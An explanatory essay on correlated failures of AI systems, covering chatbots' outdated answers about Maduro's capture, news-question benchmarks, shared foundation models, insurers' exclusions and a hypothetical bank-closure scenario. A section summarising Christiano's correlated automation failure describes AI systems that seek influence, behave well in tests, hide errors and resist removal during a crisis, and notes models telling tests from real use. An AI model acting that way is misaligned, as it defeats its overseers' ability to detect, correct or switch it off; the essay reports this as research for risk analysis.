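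A model can also misjudge how old its information is. It has no clock, so unless the developer includes today's date in the prompt, it can only infer the date from its training text, the newest of which may be a year old or more. Its guess also tends to be earlier than its training cutoff, because people keep writing about a month for years after it ends. Suppose that 100 pages about a month's events appear during that month and another 20 in each later month. When developers collect the text, the latest month has 100 pages, while the same month a year earlier has 340. The training text therefore contains relatively little about the last months before the cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that WIRED tested, has training data up to July 2025, but its maker, Anthropic, calls its knowledge reliable only up to January 2025.

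If a model with a cutoff of September 2024 is given the date, it can work out that 15 months have passed, but not what happened in them. Without a search, the best it can do is say that it has no information about that period. Perplexity's false answer described Maduro as president "as of late 2025", so it drew on fairly recent information, but that information had become wrong within a few weeks.

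Two chatbots in WIRED's test were right because they used live search. Their training cutoffs don't explain the difference, since all the known cutoffs in the test were about a year or more before the raid. Claude's answer began with a statement that the capture had not happened as of its cutoff, but Claude then searched the web and corrected the answer.

Searching costs money and makes users wait, so chatbots don't do it for every question. An automated step decides whether a question needs a search and sometimes which model should answer it. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) blames this step for the errors. When researchers at Columbia University asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, it searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model so quickly. A Perplexity spokesman told WIRED that its system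 had classified the question as "likely fraud" and sent it to a weaker model. The event was so improbable that a question about it apparently looked like a trick. If that happens often, chatbots will be least reliable about the most surprising news.

WIRED called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for models with a knowledge cutoff, while Columbia Journalism Review called them a product defect because the companies advertise up-to-date search. In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attributes them to a basic limit of language models that companies keep patching by hand. He found that ChatGPT no longer made the mistake a couple of hours later, and concluded that OpenAI had apparently fixed it. Readers of Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* also reported correct answers that afternoon. But the correct answers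 could just as well have come from chance, or from a system that searches more readily once a topic is widely reported.

Columbia Journalism Review has the better explanation of why ChatGPT failed and Claude did not, since both models had old training data. But Marcus is right that the underlying limit remains. Search supplies the missing fact for one answer but doesn't change the model, so the old answer can return whenever the chatbot skips the search, the search fails, or a company uses the model without search.

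Search can hide the problem in ordinary weeks. Suppose a chatbot wrongly skips the search for 5% of questions about politics, and 2% of such questions depend on something that has changed since the cutoff. Then 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%, of its answers are out of date. If a president is captured and 60% of the questions are suddenly about that, the share of outdated answers rises thirtyfold to 3%, even though the chatbot skips searches at the same rate as before.

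### Testing chatbots on the day's news

WIRED asked each chatbot only one question, but for *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 questions between 9 and 22 February 2026. Every day, they took the leading articles from BBC News services in six languages and used a language model to turn them into multiple-choice questions with five options. All six chatbots could search the web, and they received each question at the same time.

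Four of them got more than 90% right, led by Gemini 3 Flash with 95.6%. GPT-5 scored 85.0% and the older, smaller GPT-4o mini scored 69.0%. These scores overstate the chatbots' accuracy in ordinary use, because users don't normally supply a list of possible answers. In a separate one-day test, accuracy fell from 87% to about 70% when Suzgun and colleagues removed the options. Companies have released newer models since then, so the exact scores are probably out of date.

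Accuracy was 89% to 97% with search on and 51% to 61% with it off, which shows how much the products depend on search. Random guessing would give 20%, so the models could often infer a plausible answer from what they already knew.

Only 27 of the 1,497 errors, or 1.8%, came from mixing up dates or giving outdated information. The prompts included the current date, which people asking a chatbot about the news don't usually provide, and search was switched on. Together these prevented many of these errors, so the low share doesn't show that the Maduro mistake was a rare accident.

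More than 70% of the errors occurred because a chatbot found no useful source, or found one that covered the same topic with different details. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, averaging 79% compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. In one case, a BBC Hindi article said Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language sources give 10–12%. Chatbots from all four companies made similar substitutions, and the site they cited most for Hindi questions was the English Wikipedia.

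Live search can therefore create a new shared component, because models trained on different data can repeat the same error if they all retrieve the same page. But the chatbots' sources overlapped only partly. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and Claude never did, and even the English Wikipedia accounted for only 3.1% of the citations in Hindi. A mistake on one site would probably affect several chatbots, but only some of their answers.

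Suzgun and colleagues also changed facts in some questions to test whether the chatbots would catch the errors. Models that had scored 88% to 96% on accurate questions got only 19% to 70% of these right, and the worst model accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. ChatGPT and Perplexity made the opposite error on 3 January, when they rejected a true premise. Developers who make a model more sceptical so that it accepts fewer false premises may also make it reject more true ones. A model has to check surprising claims because true and invented ones can be equally surprising.

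The daily scores give a rough test of whether errors cluster in time. GPT-5's daily score had a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points, which is about what chance alone would produce with 150 questions a day and an accuracy of 85%. There is no sign of an unusually bad day. But two weeks is a short time in which to observe a trigger event, and each day's questions came from many articles, so even a very surprising event would have affected only some of them.

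### Learning from one incident

The San Francisco blackout proved that a power cut can make hundreds of robotaxis request help at once. Good records can also show how such a failure happened. The San Francisco records are fairly good, because Waymo's timeline and the city's complaints about the hotline both suggest that staff were overloaded, although Waymo supplied most of the numbers. The Wuhan records are much poorer, and the cause of that incident is still unknown.

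One answer from a chatbot is weaker evidence of what its other users saw. Chatbots can respond differently to the same question, so WIRED's test doesn't show what share of people received the false answer that morning. The share probably wasn't tiny, because if only one user in a hundred had received the false answer, WIRED would have had a 1% chance of seeing it on its single try. Similarly, Claude's one correct answer is weak evidence that all its other users got one too.

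A single incident is also weak evidence of how often to expect another, and the 829 cars in San Francisco count as only one observation. California had approved Waymo's commercial service there 28 months earlier. If this was the only blackout to overwhelm the remote staff in that time, and the rate was constant, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one such event every five months to one every ninety years. Waymo has also changed its software and enlarged its fleet, so even that range may not apply to the cars now on the road.

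## Could one foundation model fail everywhere in a week?

The robotaxi fleets and chatbots described so far each belonged to one company, but a foundation model can underlie products from thousands of companies, so a flaw in it could affect all of them. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Bommasani and colleagues discussed this risk as homogenization, in which more and more systems rely on the same few models and methods. They warned that "the defects of the foundation model are inherited by all the adapted models downstream" (quoted in *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it*, 2025). They also wrote that homogenization is not inevitable, and asked for research on how far it causes uniform failures in adapted models.

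Products can inherit the same flaw without failing in the same week. For that to happen, five conditions must all hold:

1. Many products and organisations run the same model.
2. The model has a latent flaw that testing missed.
3. One event pushes the inputs of many deployments towards that flaw within days.
4. Local checks don't catch the errors.
5. The errors do harm faster than anyone can repair them.

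### Many products on one model

The first condition probably holds already. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. Cost is a large part of the reason, since foundation models are so expensive that developers must reuse them many times to justify it (Bommasani and colleagues, 2022, *Picking on the Same Person*). Bommasani and colleagues thought "unprecedented systemic failures" were possible if a whole field came to depend on one or a few models, but only if the models' quirks showed up throughout the products built on them.

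Companies using the same foundation model may often avoid failing together, because they give it different instructions, connect it to different tools and documents, and stay on different versions. For this reason, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, argue for comparing complete configurations instead of models alone. In the Maduro test, answers were right with live search and wrong without it.

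These differences protect a product only if they are related to the flaw. An instruction to be brief and polite doesn't change how a chatbot handles surprising news. Adapting models separately doesn't remove every shared mistake either, as the tests of adapted image models showed.

### A flaw that testing missed

Every large model almost certainly has some undiscovered flaw. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* notes that these models are hard to interpret, and that developers train them without a particular task in mind, which makes their weaknesses hard to predict. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers also can't test a model thoroughly for every use before release, because it is hard to track everything people use it for.

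The flaw also has to be serious, and heavy use makes it less likely that a serious flaw stays hidden. Millions of people try a popular model on odd inputs every day, and its developer can learn from their complaints. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) similarly argues that discrimination in hiring may be easier to find and remove when every employer uses one algorithm than when many algorithms interact, because the single algorithm's rankings directly determine who gets a job. The paper concludes that shared algorithms are less harmful than critics suppose.

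However, their argument is about steady use, not sudden shocks. Normal use mostly reveals flaws that common inputs trigger. For example, even a hundred million conversations held before a bank fails would include none with people who have just learned of the failure.

### An event that reaches many uses

The COVID-19 lockdowns affected many kinds of model because they changed how nearly everyone spent the day. Few events do that. When a war breaks out, for example, a model that translates manuals, writes software or summarises meetings gets almost the same inputs as before.

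Suppose 10,000 products run on one model, and a war affects the tasks of 5% of them, or 500. If search, instructions or a different version of the model protect half of these, the flaw appears in the other 250, or 2.5% of all the products. That is far from everywhere, but it could be serious if the 250 include several large banks.

The flaw must also be general enough to matter in different kinds of work. A wrong fact about one bank affects only products that deal with that bank. A tendency to reject surprising news, misjudge the date or treat urgent messages as scams could do damage in many more products.

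Most events don't affect most tasks. The calendar is an exception because dates come up in almost every kind of work, but developers know it in advance and can test for it. A war affects fewer tasks but is much harder to test for, so the events that reach the most deployments are not necessarily the most dangerous.

### Errors that local checks miss

Many wrong outputs look normal, as the wrong risk figures at the Sheffield laboratory did for 20 weeks. Companies may also use one language model to check another, which works badly if both make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues had models grade one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Each grader overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct if it had chosen the same one. In some cases it overrated models from its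 own company even more.

Agreement between different companies' models isn't proof of a right answer either. In a small exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that all four models it compared got 6 of 46 difficult questions wrong. Models tended to give shared wrong answers with high confidence.

Sharing a model also has an advantage here, because only one user needs to notice the flaw for the developer to learn about it. Suppose that each of 1,000 deployments has a 1% chance per day of noticing and reporting the flaw. If they notice independently, the chance of at least one report on the first day is

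1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

The developer must then recognise that this report matters and warn the other users. The calculation also fails if all 1,000 deployments rely on the same faulty check, because the failure might then go unnoticed in every one.

### Harm that comes before repair

Many companies use a foundation model over the internet, so its developer can change it for all of them at once. The developer can add an instruction, require a web search for certain subjects or block a type of request, perhaps within hours. Going back to an earlier version also works if an update caused the problem, but it may not help with a latent flaw, which earlier versions can have too.

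But Bengio and colleagues note that fixing a model after deployment disrupts the work that depends on it, and that current measures have limited effect.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) studies AI agents, which take actions such as making payments instead of only giving answers. Nagaraj and Lee work at the US Federal Reserve, but the paper gives only their own views. In their mathematical model, adding more agents that run on the same foundation model never dilutes the risk of a common failure, much as the beta-factor model would predict. They also prove that detecting errors does not work against harm that can't be undone.

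That second result depends on the assumption that nobody can review an irreversible action in time to stop it. This is true of some actions, but a bank can hold a large payment for an hour while someone checks it. Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative, so the paper can't show how likely such a failure is.

The five conditions also affect one another. If each had a 50% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be about 3%. But an event that changes many inputs also gives staff more work, which makes errors harder to catch and repairs slower. If the last two conditions each had an 80% chance once the first three held, the chance of all five holding would be 8%. These percentages are invented, and there are no data to estimate the real ones.

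### Why insurers exclude this risk

An insurer can cover a thousand companies because it expects only a few to make large claims in the same year. That expectation fails when a single cause leads many of them to claim at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not a thousand or more claims that arise together, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*. A thousand claims of just $10 million each would total $10 billion.

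Some insurers have moved to limit their exposure. Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge* reports that W. R. Berkley proposed an exclusion for claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG wanted the option to use exclusions but had no immediate plans to do so. Chubb agreed to cover some AI risks but not "widespread" incidents in which one model's failure affects many clients at once, according to the Marketing AI Institute. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* predicts that many insurers will add AI exclusions when customers renew their policies.

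*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using mostly insurers' public statements. None of the products covered the combined losses across the market from one model's failure. Leung and colleagues also considered catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a defined disaster occurs. Nobody has yet agreed on a suitable trigger for an AI catastrophe bond, because an outage at a model's developer is easy to record but may not match its customers' losses.

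The exclusions are evidence that insurers can't price this risk, not that they think it is likely. An insurer may refuse to cover a rare event because nobody knows how rare it is. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the risk of many simultaneous AI claims as currently low or manageable through exclusions, because most deployments still have a narrow purpose. It predicts that this will change quickly as companies depend more on a few models.

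Insurers also worry about failures that don't need a trigger event. Leung and colleagues give as examples an update that makes a model worse, a security flaw, and a regulator taking a model off the market. Any of these could affect every customer even if nothing else in the world changed, so such failures may be more likely than one that depends on a war or a pandemic.

### Christiano's correlated automation failure

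In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a much worse outcome, which he called a correlated automation failure. He imagined a future in which people depend heavily on automated systems, including in business, law enforcement and the military. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack then causes a few of these systems to fail. Their failures make the disturbance larger, so more systems receive inputs unlike their training data and fail too. Frightened people add to the damage by making mistakes of their own.

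In the five conditions, one outside event reaches many deployments directly. Christiano's account adds that each failure can cause others. Suppose each failed system makes R more systems fail on average. If R is below 1, a single failure leads to this many failures in total:

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

The total is 2 if R is 0.5 and 10 if R is 0.9. If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the failures may spread until few vulnerable systems are left. Nagaraj and Lee's model has a similar threshold, which depends on how the agents are connected. A crisis could raise R by leaving staff less time to contain each failure.

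Christiano also thought some systems might contribute to the catastrophe deliberately. Developers train AI systems by keeping whatever performs well. A system that seeks influence would also perform well, because people give more responsibility to systems that seem useful and harmless. It would have a reason to behave well while people could still recover from a widespread failure. Once they no longer could, it would gain more by securing influence over what comes after the catastrophe. A crisis is a likely time for this because it makes recovery harder.

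The risk depends largely on how often training produces systems that seek influence, and Christiano wrote that he didn't know. Many different goals would give a system a reason to seek influence, and fewer match what its developers intend. But developers improve systems gradually, so they might get one that does roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Christiano found it very plausible that training would produce influence-seeking by default, though he also wrote that any precisely described catastrophe is highly unlikely.

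A system without lasting goals can make equally serious mistakes in a crisis, but it doesn't try to keep making them, so they stop once staff notice and switch it off or replace it. An influence-seeking system might hide its errors, behave well in tests after a supposed repair, or resist removal. A replacement trained the same way might also seek influence. The fourth and fifth conditions are therefore much easier to meet if the systems seek influence.

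People can become unable to switch off even a system that has no goals. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said people might not be able to take work back from AI systems because they would have no other options and because the systems could stop them. The first reason applies even if the systems don't resist. If a hospital no longer employs anyone who can assess patients without a model, it can't simply turn the model off.

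The model failures of 2020 and the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco can be explained without assuming that the systems had goals. In both cases, systems failed when their inputs changed, so neither is a precedent for systems exploiting a crisis.

### A bank closes on a Friday

In a hypothetical example, regulators close a large bank on a Friday evening and transfer its accounts to a rival. The country's customer-service chatbots, a news-summary app, and a tool that banks use to hold suspected scam transfers all run on the same foundation model. The model tends to treat surprising claims as false or fraudulent. In ordinary weeks this latent flaw is often useful, because a message about a bank's sudden closure is probably a scam.

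On Saturday, customers ask the chatbots whether their cards still work and where to send their bill payments. Some chatbots reply that the bank is open and warn that any message about its closure is fraudulent. Others answer correctly because they search the web or their owners have added a notice. The news app does best because its input includes articles about the closure, although it may call the closure unconfirmed.

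The payment tool performs worst. Scammers often tell people that their money is in danger and they should move it to a safe account. On Monday, thousands of honest customers move their savings for a similar reason. This is concept shift, because the same kind of transfer is now much less likely to be fraudulent.

Suppose one bank's tool normally holds 500 transfers a day and its staff can check 800. On Monday it holds 3,500, so 2,700 are still waiting that evening. At that rate the backlog grows to 13,500 by Friday, and some people can't pay their rent on time.

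The bank could exempt transfers between a customer's own accounts at the closed bank's successor and at other banks. This would be safer than letting through every transfer that mentions the closure, because scammers would soon start mentioning it too. If staff recognised the cause on Monday morning, they might be able to make this change the same day and prevent most of the backlog.

Most steps in this scenario have some precedent:

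| Step | Closest precedent | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Many products run on one model | A few models already serve healthcare, finance and education | Has happened |
| Customers change their behaviour within days | Card payments in the first lockdown | Has happened |
| Chatbots deny surprising news | Two of four chatbots after Maduro's capture | Has happened, but the evidence is one answer from each |
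| The payment tool holds many more honest transfers | Most banks in one survey had more false alarms in 2020 | Partly: they did not all share one model |
| Staff can't keep up | Waymo's remote staff during the blackout | Has happened |
| One flaw causes different kinds of product to fail in the same week | None | Conjecture |
| Harm outpaces repair across a whole country | None | Conjecture |

Problems at a few companies would become a widespread failure only if the two steps without a precedent also happened. The first step is doubtful partly because payment screening often relies on smaller models that banks or vendors fit to payment records. Even a bank that adds a foundation model may use it as only one of several inputs.

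A war would affect the same products in other ways. The chatbots might wrongly answer that it had not started, and the payment tool might hold money people were sending to relatives who had fled. War could also damage power supplies and communications, which would slow repairs but also stop some of the products from running.

### Precautions and their costs

Companies can prepare for world events by inventing news and testing their products with the messages customers might send in response. This is harder when a product searches the web, because its searches won't find reports of the invented event. Testers would have to supply false news pages in a closed system, and repeat the work whenever the model or its instructions change.

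A rehearsal can be useful without matching the exact event, because a model that wrongly rejects news of an invented bank closure may also reject news of a real coup. But rehearsals would be much less informative about the influence-seeking systems Christiano described. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and an influence-seeking model could behave well only in tests.

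A developer can also stagger an update by giving it to some customers before others. This limits the damage from a faulty update, but the old and new versions may share a hidden flaw. The developer also has to maintain several versions at once, and some customers have to wait for improvements and security fixes.

A second supplier helps only if its model is right where the first one is wrong. Kim and colleagues tested 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even if they came from different companies.

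A vote among models from many suppliers may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute what such figures show about the models. When they allowed for some questions being harder than others, most of the excess agreement disappeared. However, they had to estimate how hard each question was from the models' own mistakes, so if every model has the same weakness, the questions that expose it will simply look hard. The cause of the agreement matters less to a company that needs a backup model, because two models that do badly on the same questions will often fail together either way.

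The choice of supplier can still make a difference. Tieman and Markou measured the similarity of 38 models by compressing their answers together, since answers that share patterns compress better. The least similar models had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar ones. The link was modest, and the tests used exam-style questions rather than a sudden change in the world. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) adds that many equally accurate models can make conflicting predictions, but that standard training often fails to produce this variety unless developers aim for it.

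Using a second supplier means paying for another contract and testing every product twice. The backup also needs enough spare capacity, because many companies may switch to it on the same day. Leung and colleagues stress that this capacity must be real, which a company can check by practising the switch. The company also has to find out which model each product uses, because two vendors may build on the same one. Blier-Wong (2026) warns in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* that insurers also become dependent on shared predictions and providers when they reuse the same models.

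Alarms on changed inputs can give an early warning, but they also go off when nothing is wrong. If a company tracks 50 features of its inputs and each causes a false alarm on 1% of days, it will get a false alarm every two days on average, and staff may learn to ignore all alarms. Making the alarms less sensitive could reduce this to one every 20 days, but they would then miss smaller changes. Even a real change in the inputs doesn't mean the outputs are wrong, so a sensible first response to an alarm is to check a random sample of outputs by hand.

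If the outputs are wrong, the company needs a fallback that doesn't rely on the same staff, who may already be overwhelmed. It can replace a chatbot with a fixed page showing the regulator's announcement. A payment tool can let small transfers through and delay large ones, though this will miss some small frauds and make some honest customers wait. Trained people are more flexible, but the company has to pay them in ordinary weeks when they have little to do. An outside call centre costs less, but other banks may be relying on the same one.

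Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring can't remove the risk of a common failure, and that the only way to reduce it is to limit dependence on any single model beforehand. Their argument is persuasive for actions that nobody can stop or undo. But a delay on large transfers gives staff time to stop many of the worst mistakes, and it probably costs much less than replacing the shared model.
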